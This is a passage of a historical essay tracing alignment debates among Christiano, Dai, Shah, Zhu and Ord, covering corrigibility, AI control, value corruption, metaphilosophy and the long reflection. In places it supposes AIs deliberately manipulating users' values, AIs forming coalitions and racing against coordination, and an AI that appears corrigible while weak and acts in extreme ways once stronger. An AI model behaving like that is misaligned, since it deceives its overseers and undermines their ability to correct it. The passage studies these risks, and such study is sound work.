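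One commenter raised a different objection to the third step, doubting that people could give new instructions to an AI that already ran the world. If people discovered new principles of decision-making during their century in the box, an AI designed without those principles might be unable to understand their request. The reply was that an AI could aim to do whatever people wanted at the time, which might include stepping aside for a better design. The commenter thought this amounted to giving the AI authority for only a limited period, which was the point of the objection.

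### Mergers between AIs

Dai's third objection was that the AI might not be able to wait 100 years. Dai expected AIs to form coalitions and then merge, because a single AI with combined goals would waste less on conflict and duplicated work. The strongest coalition might destroy everyone else, so an AI waiting for instructions might lose unless it rewrote itself into a form that could join a coalition. Dai expected the AI to change itself badly or be left behind unless its designers solved the philosophical problems of merging in advance or understood metaphilosophy well enough for the AI to solve them.

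Christiano thought a simple deal would capture most of the benefit. Two AIs with equal influence could build a new AI that gathers resources for both, and toss a coin later to decide which of them controls the resources. Neither would have to know its final values before the toss.

Dai replied that the coin toss is unfair to anyone who dislikes risk. Suppose A and B will share 100 galaxies, either equally or by a coin toss that gives the winner 99 and the loser one. A values each galaxy as much as the last, while B values each doubling of their share equally.

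| | Equal split | Coin toss for 99 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 galaxies | As good as 50 galaxies for certain |
| B | 50 galaxies | As good as about 10 galaxies for certain |

The toss leaves A no worse off but takes away most of what B had, so if the toss is what happens when negotiations fail, B will accept a very poor deal to avoid it. Dai also thought that an AI that accepted only one kind of merger could lose to more flexible rivals or be exploited by them.

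Christiano answered that something like a coin toss was the default anyway. An agent that doesn't mind risk can keep making large bets until it has lost everything or is strong enough to win a war. A law could prevent this, but a world that could enforce such a law could also stop dangerous coalitions. He wanted to show that people already knew of many reasonable strategies, so a lack of philosophical understanding need not put them at a serious disadvantage. He added that he wasn't proposing to write any bargaining rule into the AI.

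Dai offered a case in which bargaining would be unavoidable. A, B and C each hold a third of the universe, and A and B can destroy C and take its share only if they join forces. Christiano didn't think this raised the expected losses by much. He thought their main difference was that he wanted arguments that particular problems were damaging enough to be worth working on, while Dai wanted an argument that there would be no damaging problems. Dai expected AIs to face important and urgent philosophical problems that nobody could list in advance, so examples could not fully support his claim, and answering them could not refute it. He mentioned bargaining and self-improvement only as two problems that people could already foresee.

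### Christiano's model of what control is worth

Christiano also argued that AI control would not be much less valuable even if Dai was right about philosophical hurdles. Some technologies might destroy the world unless people coordinate well enough to stop anyone from using them, and philosophical mistakes might cause disaster unless people can also keep anyone from acting on crude answers. The same institutions could deal with both problems, and Christiano called building them "getting our house in order".

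His model uses two probabilities. P1 is the chance that the world coordinates before anyone builds AI that would be catastrophic without a solution to control. P2 is the chance that it coordinates before the hurdle after that, which could be a destructive technology or a philosophical problem.

If humanity never solves control, it survives only if it coordinates before dangerous AI arrives, which has probability P1. If it solves control and faces no later hurdles, it is certain to survive, so solving control adds 1 − P1 to its chance of survival. If it solves control but faces another hurdle, it survives only if it coordinates before reaching that hurdle, which has probability P2, so solving control adds P2 − P1.

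Christiano claimed that P2 − P1 is at least half of 1 − P1. In other words, if the world has not coordinated before dangerous AI arrives, it has at least an even chance of coordinating by the next hurdle. The table shows what happens when P1 is 0.2 and P2 is high or low.

| P1 | P2 | Value of control with no later hurdle | Value of control with a later hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
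| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the later hurdle halves the value of solving control, the largest reduction Christiano thought it could cause. In the second, the world has only a one-in-ten chance of coordinating between AI and the next hurdle, so solving control is worth a tenth as much as before and mostly lets humanity survive until the next disaster.

Christiano thought Dai's argument would lower the value of control by less than half in practice, because both of them already expected destructive technologies. In his view, philosophical hurdles would only mean the world had to coordinate sooner. He noted that he was measuring value as a share of all the value the universe could hold. If Dai was right, money might do more good elsewhere, so the value of control work in dollars could fall further.

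Dai thought one half was far too high. Christiano had argued in an article only that AI might help people coordinate as much as it helps them create destructive technology, and Dai couldn't see how that supported an even chance. Neither had evidence for a particular number, but the model shows how much depends on it. In the second row, once people have solved control, anything that raised P2 from 0.28 to 0.6 would add 0.32, four times as much as solving control added. If Dai's pessimism is right and metaphilosophy would help people past the next hurdle, it could be very valuable, but it would be worth little without a solution to control.

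Dai also rejected the comparison between philosophical hurdles and destructive technologies. An AI that wants paperclips has as much reason as anyone to help enforce a ban on a technology that would destroy the world, because its paperclips would be destroyed too. But it has no reason to help anyone past a philosophical hurdle. If AIs that serve humans have to pause while humans slowly decide how to merge or improve themselves safely, the paperclip AI won't join a global agreement to wait. It will go ahead with others like it and take a larger share. If Dai is right, P2 is lower for philosophical hurdles than for weapons, because some of the most powerful parties would want coordination to fail.

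One commenter answered that AIs that don't serve humans may not have simple goals either. A messy training process could produce an AI whose values are as hard to work out as a human's, and which might need a long time to think. Some of these AIs could be on the losing side. This weakens Dai's contrast but doesn't remove it, because a few AIs with simple goals might be enough to start the race, and the others would then have to keep up or lose.

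A commenter in the same discussion warned that coordination carries its own risk, because an authority that prevents dangerous mistakes has to decide what counts as a mistake and might forbid people to act on new philosophical ideas it does not accept. The commenter therefore thought that some people working on alignment should remain free of its restrictions.

### Whether an AI is benign if its user is misled

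Christiano described his goal as a general recipe for turning a promising line of AI research into an AI that was *benign* and about as capable as the unsafe version. Dai thought an AI clearly wasn't benign if it led the person controlling it to settle on false philosophical conclusions, especially about their own values. It might do this directly, or by letting hostile messages from other AIs reach that person. Since nobody understood metaphilosophy, Dai asked how Christiano could ever show that an AI would not do this, and wondered whether he planned to assume an AI was benign until somebody proved otherwise.

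Christiano answered that an AI which let hostile messages through was "definitely benign" in his sense. By *malign* he meant "actively optimizing for something bad", and an AI could fail through incompetence without doing that. He wrote that a window is also benign, although it won't protect anyone from seeing something that drives them mad. If an AI tries to help its user deliberate in the way the user prefers, and the user still reaches a false conclusion, the AI is benign and the deliberation has gone wrong, which can also happen without AI.

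Christiano expected a benign AI to offer some protection. If its user believed it was better to think about a question later, without an AI's involvement, the AI would try to keep that option open. He also hoped that people with a powerful, benign AI could cope with hostile ones.

Much of this dispute was about the meaning of "benign". By Christiano's definition, a person could own a perfectly benign AI and still suffer the disaster Dai feared. A narrow definition lets researchers make progress on an AI's motives without first deciding which philosophical conclusions are true. But the protection Christiano described depends on users knowing when to put off a decision. Someone who has accepted a persuasive false argument may see no reason to wait, and an AI that respects their preferences will help them act on the argument.

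Dai found it strange that so few other people had commented on Christiano's ideas online, and asked for an invitation to any MIRI workshop that discussed them. Christiano suggested that he and Dai return to the disagreement when his research was further along and he knew whether "benign" was a useful concept.

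## 2018–2019: Corrigible AI and the argument from philosophical difficulty

By June 2017 Christiano had moved on from the word "benign". In *Corrigibility* (2017), he wrote that several of his earlier arguments should have been about corrigibility instead. He wanted AI that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about what it was doing, clarify his preferences and keep effective control of his resources. He also wanted it to make sure his later AIs kept doing these things.

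### A larger target

Christiano thought making an AI corrigible was much easier than giving it the right values. An act-based agent turns off when its overseer presses the off button because that is what the overseer wants at that moment, so it needs no special incentive to accept shutdown. It also doesn't need a detailed model of human preferences, since even a crude one would predict that people want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. Yudkowsky had suggested that such predictions only look easy to humans. Christiano answered that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is fairly easy for any mind, compared with inventing a deceptive plan.

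Christiano also expected small errors to shrink. Suppose an AI manages money for someone who cares about farm animals more than the AI realises. If this mistake were part of a fixed goal, the AI would pass it on to any successor it built and would have a reason to stop her from correcting it. A corrigible AI would treat its picture of her preferences as rough and, because she would want it to have a better one, would try to build a successor that understands her better. Christiano called this "a broad basin of attraction" because many slightly wrong starting points would lead to the same acceptable outcome. Designers would only have to get close enough, and the AI would not have to share humanity's values or philosophical views exactly.

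Christiano acknowledged that this was a simplification and that some small changes to a mind would still move it out of the basin. Yudkowsky worried that an AI could seem corrigible while it was weak, then behave in extreme ways when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasoned, rather than to be a principle that it would reconsider. But he granted that an AI that had learned to be corrigible could still fail for the same reasons that other learned behaviour does.

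If Christiano is right, the AI's errors about its overseer will shrink, but the overseer's own errors may not. For example, if she is sure, wrongly, that lobsters feel nothing, a more accurate model of her preferences will still include a preference for cheap lobster farming. If she also wants to know when she is wrong, a corrigible AI would try to tell her, but it would first have to be able to recognize her mistake.

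A reader of the essay raised a problem like the one Dai saw in mergers between AIs. If an owner can override any promise its AI makes, other AIs can't trust the AI more than they trust its owner. The reply was to treat binding agreements as a separate problem. For example, an AI that enforces a treaty might answer to a court rather than to either side, though someone would have to design the court.

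### What the definition left out

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano defined alignment in terms of an AI's motives and set aside "the problem of figuring out which thing is right". A well-meaning AI could still make moral errors, and fixing them was part of alignment only to the extent that it helped get the AI to try to do what its operator wants. For example, an AI asked whether it would be wrong to delete a group of emulated workers might think hard and wrongly conclude that they have no feelings. If the workers were deleted as a result, this definition would not count the mistake as an alignment failure. Christiano left such cases out because he thought they were much less urgent and expected them to need totally different techniques.

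Shah welcomed the definition when the essay appeared on the Alignment Forum later in 2018. He read it as dividing the work into building an AI that is trying to do what people want and then making it competent enough to succeed. He thought the first task contained the major, urgent difficulty, because an AI that was trying to help would make mistakes but would be much less likely to cause human extinction.

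Dai agreed that the division was useful but thought it misplaced some crucial and urgent problems. Helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs now counted as matters of competence, which Dai thought would lead readers to assume they mattered less. Even using "alignment" in Christiano's sense felt to Dai like agreeing with Christiano's priorities.

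Dai and Christiano argued at length about the word "alignment". MIRI's reference site, Arbital, had defined it as the whole topic of developing advanced AI that produces good outcomes in the real world. Dai wanted to keep that meaning and call the narrower problem "AI motivation". Christiano replied that almost everyone who used the word was in practice talking about the narrower problem, as MIRI had when it introduced the term, and that "alignment" naturally suggests pointing an AI in the right direction. He accepted that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most, and said he should not have written that the problems his definition excluded were much less urgent. He kept the definition, but on AXRP in 2021 he specified "intent alignment", which made his meaning clear.

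The line between bad motives and mistakes was also unclear. Dai imagined an AI that perfectly imitates a well-meaning human and can consult a superintelligent question-answering machine. The imitation carelessly asks a question that sets the machine working towards something terrible. Shah first called this a failure of competence, then decided that the combined system had no single motive to judge. Christiano thought the combined system was not aligned in any situation where the human would ask such a question. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked about an AI that tries to infer what its user wants from the user's behaviour and gets it completely wrong. It is hard to say whether that AI is still trying to do what the user wants or is pursuing something unrelated. So some philosophical errors could count as alignment failures after all, depending on who describes them.

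Christiano and Dai also disagreed about how to describe the problem of changing values. Christiano proposed treating it as helping people's values change in the way they would like. Dai objected that this implicitly assumes there are no moral truths for people to get wrong. Mathematicians have preferences about how their beliefs change, but mostly they want the beliefs to be true. If there are moral truths, a person could accurately describe how they want their values to develop and still be choosing a bad method, and an AI that understood this might warn them.

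Christiano didn't see why the problem was easier without moral truths. People can be mistaken about what they want in an idealised sense, so an AI would have much the same reasons to warn them even without moral truths. He thought moral truths might help by giving changing preferences something fixed to converge on. His answer works if "what the user wants" means what they would want after excellent reflection. Dai pointed out that most people don't use the phrase that way. A developer who took it in the everyday sense could build an AI that met the definition and never questioned its user's moral views.

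### Human safety problems

Machine learning researchers already knew that a model can work well on examples like those it learned from and fail on others. An image classifier trained on daytime photographs may misread photographs taken at night, a problem called *distributional shift*. People can also create an *adversarial example* by making tiny changes to a picture so that the classifier confidently gives the wrong answer.

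In December 2018 Dai argued in two posts that human judgment probably has the same weaknesses. People's moral sense developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and nobody has tested it outside them. Dai had earlier asked Shah to think of a human as a very badly designed AI, full of security holes and confused about its own goals, that had passed safety tests only on a small range of inputs. On this view, an AI that defers to a human relies on a component that nobody would approve in an engineered system.

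Dai was most worried about two ways this could go wrong. An AI trying to help might accidentally corrupt its user's values. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or invent something far more addictive than video games and social media. If asked for the best argument on a moral question, it could produce one that was wrong but extremely persuasive. By searching for what people most like, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples.

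Other AIs might also corrupt people's values on purpose, because their owners would gain from it. Dai thought attackers would have a large advantage. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, since it is easy to check whether the target has been persuaded. Training an AI to block manipulation is much harder, because nobody can say exactly how manipulation differs from useful discussion. Someone could refuse all contact with the outside world, including with other people who might be passing on an AI's messages, but that would also stop their moral growth. People who think they already know what they value could tolerate this isolation much more easily than people who are still working it out.

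One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong, since an aligned AI is supposed to take those values as its standard. If someone's values lead to a strange answer in a strange situation, perhaps that is what they value. Dai had no formal answer, but thought that values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and give more or less random answers outside it. Dai saw these random extrapolations as closer to a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, which seems more arbitrary than one that has a deep justification or that someone learned as a child in familiar circumstances.

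Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. He agreed that quick moral intuitions would be badly wrong in unfamiliar circumstances, but argued that people can also reason slowly and notice when something is odd. Such reasoning, he said, had already taken people far from the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai replied that intuition and reasoning can both fail in the same direction, as they do when people reason their way to what they want to believe. Dai thought Nazism and cults showed humans exploiting such weaknesses in other humans, and that a superintelligent AI would be much better at it. These examples show that the weakness exists, but they are weaker evidence of its extent, since most people never join a cult.

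Dai was puzzled that he was apparently the first person to publicise the comparison, and asked whether safety researchers were too focused on narrow technical problems, too optimistic or worried about public relations. Shah suggested that silence often meant agreement, because people mostly comment when they disagree. He added that researchers who improve safety step by step as AI improves can leave this problem for later. Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs and supported work on the problem, but thought his own time was better spent on intent alignment, where he had built up years of knowledge. The Alignment Forum later created a page on the subject, *Human-AI Safety*, where the first four posts listed are all by Dai.

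Christiano's main reply was that an AI can be corrigible to someone other than the person using it, such as an idealised version of that person in safer surroundings. Dai had proposed a hybrid design along these lines, in which an AI that at first depends on real people could later be guided by idealised ones and undo any corruption that had happened in the meantime. Relying on idealised people brings back some of the difficulties of Christiano's 2012 proposal, including the need to decide which idealisation to trust.

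Christiano and Dai also tried to estimate the damage. Christiano said a strong case for concern would have to show roughly that the values people act on depend heavily on their surroundings, that new kinds of change could move those values further than past ones did, and that the shift within a single generation might be enough to halve the value of the future. Neither had data that could settle the question, but Dai understood Christiano's own estimate of the loss to be about 2 percent.

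### How many people could safely have enormous power

In 2018, LessWrong poster Alex Zhu put the doubt about human overseers in its most extreme form. Zhu imagined a button that would make one named person a quadrillion times more powerful, with a faster, more intelligent mind and enough resources to overpower everyone else, and asked how many people would be safe choices.

Zhu feared that most people would fall into what he called an *epistemic pit*, a wrong conclusion that takes an enormous or infinite time to escape. No ideology has yet dominated the whole world, so people who are wrong keep meeting others who disagree. Someone with absolute power would have much less reason to listen to them. Zhu thought, for example, that if the button went to a religious leader, the whole world would probably stay religious forever.

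Zhu called what such a person would need *metaphilosophical competence*, roughly philosophical competence combined with good judgment about risk. A person who had it would find true beliefs fairly quickly, make that a priority and avoid irreversible mistakes in the meantime. Zhu guessed that fewer than 100 living people had enough of it for a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe, but said this was a weakly held intuition.

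Knowing that they were not ready might not be enough to protect the person. They could plan to use their power only to study metaphilosophy, but then face a nuclear threat or an engineered virus, decide that only a stronger AI could save them, and build one before they understood how to do it safely. Zhu thought an AI that wants only paperclips would face the same danger, since it too would want any more powerful successor to avoid irreversible mistakes.

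Like Jessica Taylor that year, Zhu saw MIRI's theoretical work as an attempt to formalise this competence. Zhu gave the example of logical induction, MIRI's theory of how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. On this reading, MIRI was trying to write down part of what good reasoning is so that a person or an AI could have it before becoming powerful.

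One commenter thought Zhu's estimate could not be right, because more than 1 percent of people would use the power to let the world carry on debating much as it does now, while preventing obvious disasters such as nuclear war. The commenter argued that if this approach is safe enough for humanity, it should be safe enough for those people too. One percent of humanity in 2018 was about 76 million people, so the two estimates differed by a factor of several hundred thousand. The commenter also asked why ordinary researchers could be expected to solve problems that a vastly more intelligent person could not.

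Zhu conceded that giving power to the hundredth-best person would probably be better than the way things were going. Waiting might allow people to learn more about metaphilosophy first, so that whoever then gained power would begin with better judgment. The concession changes the claim from one about human reasoning in general to one about how good a start someone needs.

Another commenter asked how anyone could tell that they were in an epistemic pit, since from inside it looks like a correct conclusion that nobody has refuted. Zhu answered that sound metaphilosophical principles would serve exactly this purpose. Zhu also thought that humanity was already in several pits, and gave as an example its failure to see what Buddhist enlightenment has to teach. Many readers would say that Zhu was in a pit on this point, and the two sides have no agreed test for deciding who is right.

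### Five routes to a good outcome

On 10 February 2019 Dai collected these worries into a single argument in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. It began as a comment on someone else's list of reasons to care about AI safety, which left out Dai's own reason. Dai (2019) started from the premise that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and asked how that could happen even if everything else about AI went well. Dai had originally seen only the three approaches from the 2013 post, but other people had since suggested two more, which made Dai slightly more optimistic.

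The routes below are those in the post. Most of the obstacles come from Dai's other writing.

| Route | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. People solve all the important philosophical problems first and program the answers into the AI. | Philosophy moves slowly, and the builders would miss problems they had not foreseen. |
| 2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI. | Few people have tried, and there are no clear hints about how to begin. |
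| 3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to do it. | It may learn the wrong thing, and nobody knows how to check. |
| 4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before people colonise space, and humans spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy. | Some groups may refuse to stop, or leave the agreement later. |
| 5. AIs are corrigible to their users, and protect those who care about philosophy until they have the answers. | AIs may corrupt their users' values, and careful users may lose out to careless ones. |

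The fourth route is the long reflection. The fifth is close to what Christiano had been defending since 2013. It requires that some users care about getting philosophy right, and that their AIs keep them safe and win them a fair share of the universe. There must also be enough of these users to make the future as a whole mostly good, and their ignorance must not cause a disaster before they find the answers.

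Dai claimed that something would probably go wrong on each route, not that any of them was impossible. Humanity needs only one route to work, so the overall chance of success could still be respectable. It would be about 41 percent if each route had an independent 10 percent chance of working, but the chances are not independent. The competition that would break up the agreement in route 4 would also hurt the careful users in route 5, and if philosophy is simply too hard for humans, routes 1 and 2 both fail.

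The quickest objection came from a commenter who distrusts any claim that there are "only" so many ways to do something. The commenter gave the example of Soviet physicists who rejected an approach for years because of a theoretical difficulty called the Landau pole. That approach later produced the most precise theory in physics, even though its mathematics remained inconsistent. The commenter suggested that AI alignment might likewise succeed without anyone resolving the philosophical problems. Dai answered that the ways in question were just the ones people had come up with so far, but that if people look for a long time and every plausible approach seems hard, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. The commenter agreed and mentioned the long failure to find a quantum theory of gravity.

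Experiments can justify trusting a theory that makes precise predictions, even if its foundations are messy. The Landau pole is therefore an encouraging example for problems that give feedback, but much less encouraging for the question of whether emulations are conscious.

William_S, another commenter, asked whether the argument was about a good future or only the best possible one, since humanity might not need to solve many hard problems for its descendants to live happy lives. Dai thought there was a significant chance that people would be that lucky, but didn't want to rely on it. William_S then accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because a great deal of value might be at stake, but did not accept that efforts to reach a pretty good future were doomed without it. Dai answered that value corruption could spoil even a modestly good future.

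Someone also suggested a sixth route, in which AI makes hard philosophical problems easier. The examples given were computer tournaments, which had taught people something about cooperation, and Conway's Game of Life, a simple computer simulation that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had used to think more clearly about free will. Someone replied that these examples had only made existing ideas clearer to more people. A different reader proposed that nobody should ever act irreversibly on a philosophical answer. That would prevent the worst mistakes, but it would lose an astronomical amount of value if some of the answers were right.

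### Why copying philosophers may not work

By 2019, Route 3 had become the natural one to hope for, because machine learning was producing skills that nobody could program by hand. Dai explained the problem with this route in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, published the same day.

Dai suggested there that philosophy is a slow method that works on almost any problem. People turn to it when a situation is so new that their usual methods and intuitions no longer apply. Because it is slow, they do best to use it to look for faster methods, as natural philosophers did when they developed the methods of science. On this account, philosophy is how humans cope with distributional shift, which machine learning tends to handle badly.

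The obvious way to automate philosophy would be to train a model on the path human philosophy has taken and have the model extend it. A model that copies the past well may still go wrong in new territory. A chess or drug-discovery program that goes wrong will start losing games or proposing drugs that fail, but a philosophy program might keep producing arguments that look excellent. In the discussion with Shah, Dai called this method risky compared with leaving the work to humans and said that nobody had proposed a better one. Shah agreed that this particular method would not work.

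### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Dai and Shah had begun to argue about deferral in 2018, in the discussion of Christiano's definition. Shah accepted that metaphilosophy is hard and that humanity has to solve it eventually. If an AI's operators agreed with this, he thought they would probably solve it with the AI's help, since people who no longer have to worry about food or disease can take their time. If the operators disagreed, he was very pessimistic about the AI working on it anyway. He wanted the AI to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime.

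Dai asked how an AI could tell which actions have a high impact before it knows what matters. Destroying a wetland, for example, has little impact on someone who cares only about people. Alex Turner, who researched ways of limiting an AI's side effects, answered that an AI might not need to know what matters. In his experiments, he had penalised an AI for changing how well it could achieve various goals, and this produced the cautious behaviour he wanted even when the goals were simple or random. That is encouraging for preventing physical side effects, such as destroyed wetlands or broken vases. It seems less likely to help with a persuasive argument, which can change a person's values without changing much else.

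Shah also hoped that people would coordinate to delay technologies that might corrupt them. Dai asked why, if coordination is that easy, people shouldn't use it to delay AI until someone solves the problem of its motives. Shah replied that AI development was already under way, but people had not yet settled what to use powerful AI for, and they accept limits more easily on something they don't have yet. Dai asked whether the same argument would have sounded just as good when AI was new. By Shah's reasoning, people should have accepted limits more easily then, but nobody stopped AI development.

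When Dai posted the argument from philosophical difficulty, Shah showed Dai the opinion he planned to print in his newsletter. Shah called philosophical difficulty a real problem that almost nobody was working on, but he was most optimistic that the fifth route would "just work", because enough of the people overseeing AI would care about these questions. Dai objected that this left out accidental and deliberate value corruption, and that nobody had sketched a plausible way to prevent either without first solving problems such as metaphilosophy.

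On accidental corruption, Shah thought overseers who cared about philosophy would think about changes in their values, as many people in the field already did. If they told their AI about the danger and were cautious enough, he thought, a corrigible AI would take care not to corrupt them. He was much less sure about deliberate corruption, but thought it was an incentive problem that policy work might address rather than a typical case of philosophical difficulty.

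Dai replied that the overseers might not be the ones who decide. Companies compete for customers, so an AI will have to do what its user wants, and the user may be neither careful nor interested in philosophy. The companies could agree to keep dangerous options away from users, but the technology might leak or be reinvented. The companies would also hold tremendous power over everyone else, and such power tends to corrupt people too. Even people who want to be careful may not know how. An AI in a fast-moving world might need to ask its user about many things, and some of the questions could themselves corrupt the user.

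Shah hoped most of the power would stay with the overseers. Users might harm themselves, but wider government would stop them from seriously harming everyone else. He agreed that the companies' power was a problem. He thought the remaining difficulties would exist without AI, because a question that corrupts someone when an AI asks it would presumably also corrupt them if they thought of it themselves. The AI could put off dangerous questions while it helped people develop a theory of value corruption.

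This is true of any single question, but a person thinking alone comes up with such questions slowly and usually has friends who are not thinking about the same one at the time. A widely used AI could put the same question to a billion people on the same day. Waiting is also a poor option for someone whose competitors do not wait, as Dai had argued against Christiano two years earlier.

Shah asked whether these objections applied equally to routes 1 to 3. Dai thought they did not, because an AI that could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or that took its guidance from idealised humans, could repair its user's values after it became powerful enough, whereas a corrigible AI would go on serving a user who had become corrupt.

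Shah's answer was the strongest on his side. He argued that if metaphilosophy or the hybrid design is the best approach, the overseer and the corrigible AI can work on it together, which should be easier than it is for humans alone today. Corrigibility would then be a good way to pursue the other approaches rather than an alternative to them.

Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much with it, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology. He added that any corruption that happened before the AI switched to a better design would probably be permanent.

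Shah saw two possible meanings in this. Dai might mean that metaphilosophy is so hard that AI can't help, in which case working on it now would not change anything. Or Dai might mean that AI won't be able to help unless people start first. Shah could see no argument for that, since people could tell the AI that they care about metaphilosophy and had been busy with something more urgent.

Dai's reply can still hold if there is a third possibility, which is that people need some understanding of philosophical reasoning to judge an AI's work on it, just as someone who knows no Chinese can't tell whether a translator is any good. Early work would then be useful even if it solved nothing, because people would be more likely to spot bad help. Dai made a similar point later in the discussion.

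*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a post from December 2025, raises another difficulty for Shah's plan. An AI that is good at philosophy should seemingly have moral doubts and want to keep its options open, rather than "blindly serve" what humans intend. But a corrigible AI has to accept correction even from humans who are wrong. One commenter suggested dividing the work among different systems, so that some do philosophical research without acting on it, others act for people and institutions, and others just follow instructions, but was unsure whether the conflict would recur. Dividing the work would make it easier to keep the systems obedient, but someone would still have to decide whether the research was right.

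### Whether AI widens the gap

Shah said it would be decisive for him if a corrigible AI couldn't help with hard philosophical problems. When he asked Dai for arguments, he separated two claims he had previously conflated. Almost everyone agrees with the first, that technology advances faster than philosophy. The important one was the second, that AI would make this gap grow faster.

The answer depends partly on how one measures time. Suppose new technology raises ten hard philosophical questions a century and people settle two of them, so the backlog grows by eight. If AI makes both processes ten times faster, the backlog grows by 80 a century. Christiano preferred to measure time by the amount of thinking done, and on that measure nothing has changed, because the backlog still grows by eight for every century's worth of thinking at the old pace. In calendar time, though, people have a tenth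 as long to deal with each question. Dai's case is strongest if AI speeds up technology more than philosophy, because the backlog then grows faster on either measure.

Dai thought AI would speed up technology more than philosophy, because the most obvious way of automating philosophy is unsafe. People would have to choose between using AI mainly for technology, and widening the gap, or using it for philosophy too, and risking being led astray. Shah replied that technology is also hard to automate, because most experiments take place in the real world and produce little data, whereas the internet contains a great deal of philosophical writing. He suggested that AI could therefore speed up philosophy more, though he offered this as a plausible story rather than a firm prediction.

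Dai answered that there must be at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophical ones. More importantly, he argued, technological results can be tested. An engineer can build a bridge or simulate it, and even a few such tests make it hard for a project to go badly wrong without anyone noticing. Developers can therefore push AI much harder in technology than in philosophy.

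Shah accepted this for AI that works on the problems directly. But he thought there was too little data for that approach to succeed, and that people would have to use a less direct one, such as having the AI build up long chains of human reasoning. In that case, he saw reason to be pessimistic about solving metaphilosophy, but not to expect technology to gain more from AI. He thought the greater number of scientific papers continued the existing imbalance in effort without making it worse.

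Dai also expected market demand to favour technical ability. Companies already spent far more on technology than on philosophy, and would probably divide their effort on AI in the same way. AIs could then have a worse balance between technical and philosophical ability than humans have. Shah treated this as a reason for general pessimism rather than for preferring one route over another.

Shah expected AI to have roughly the same mixture of abilities as people, because developers seemed to be producing it in roughly the way evolution produced people. He had in mind systems such as GPT-2, an early language model, and programs that had learned to play complex video games. He thought the gap between technical and philosophical ability might even shrink. Animals have some technical ability but no philosophical ability, so humans are probably only just capable of philosophy, and there may be more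 room to improve at it. Shah called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

Dai agreed that this could happen, since humans acquired philosophical ability for reasons nobody understands and AI might acquire it for the same reasons. This was the most hopeful explanation in Dai's 2010 post, but Dai still thought it was too risky to depend on. If it proved false when human-level AI arrived, it would be late to start looking for an alternative. And if AIs appeared to help with philosophy, people who did not understand metaphilosophy could not tell whether the help was real. Shah called the risk of depending on a mysterious ability a strong argument for Dai's position.

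The point about checking seems even stronger, because people would still have to know which of AI's philosophical conclusions to accept even if AI sped up philosophy more than technology. Shah's arguments give some reason to expect that AI could do good philosophy, but less reason to expect that people could recognise it.

Shah also asked whether AI was the source of the problem or only made an existing problem more urgent. He thought the problem arose because humans judge badly in unfamiliar situations, which progress of any kind keeps creating. Dai largely agreed and would have been quite concerned about a future without AI, though he thought moral progress would then have had a better chance of keeping up. Dai noted that AI does create some philosophical problems, such as the questions about decision theory in MIRI's approach.

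By the end, both had shifted their positions. Dai said that the arguments against the fifth route were not conclusive and that someone might find a clever way round them. Dai did not object to people working on corrigibility, and mainly wanted to avoid statements so favourable to it that nobody would look closely at the alternatives. Shah said that he was not strongly against work on metaphilosophy, though he would not do it himself, and that Dai's position was reasonable even given Shah's own beliefs.

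He also admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism. His best argument was that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had upset people's values. But he recognized that if technology had corrupted his ancestors' values, he would have inherited the corrupted values and would think that things had gone well. He was still optimistic, but he removed the line saying so from the newsletter.

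## 2018–2026: Buying time for philosophy or having AI do it

If philosophy is falling behind technology, people can slow technology down or speed philosophy up. In 2019 Dai and Shah argued mostly about whether AI would speed up philosophy. Other writers had meanwhile begun to describe how humanity might slow down technology.

### The long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill described a "long reflection" in a 2018 podcast interview, and the philosopher Toby Ord made it part of a strategy for humanity in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, a condition Ord calls existential security. It would then spend a long time working out what kind of future is best before taking steps it could not undo.

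Dai's 2019 list of routes placed this period after the arrival of advanced AI. In the comments on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord explained that he had meant it to come before superintelligent AI, and that he thought MacAskill had too. People would rely on narrower, safer tools instead, such as Wikipedia and theorem provers. Ord thought the reflection should ideally last thousands of years. By his calculation, humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

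Hanson, the economist who had once shared a blog with Yudkowsky, is the best-known critic of the idea. Ord replied that he and MacAskill wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading across the galaxy. He said Hanson was attacking a plan nobody had proposed, in which all new technologies and choices would have to wait until someone proved them safe or the reflection ended. Delaying only radical steps would be much less stifling, but somebody would still have to decide which steps are radical and stop everyone from taking them for thousands of years.

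The reflection might also reach the wrong conclusions. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes worries that the outcome would depend on the rules for governing it and running its debates, and that there is no obvious way to tell which of the many plausible rules are correct. One commenter on Dai's post gave the example of people who plan to learn a great many facts before settling their ethics. They have to choose what to read first, and everything they read will affect how they understand what they read later.

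Ord is optimistic because humanity has made so much moral progress in the last three thousand years, often when only a few scattered people were free to think about moral questions. He thinks that if people avoid the traps and take long enough, they should find the answers. Byrnes suspects that values drift from one generation to the next, and that this feels like progress because each generation judges the past by its own values. The improvement Ord points to could be drift of this kind.

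### Correcting people as well as giving them time

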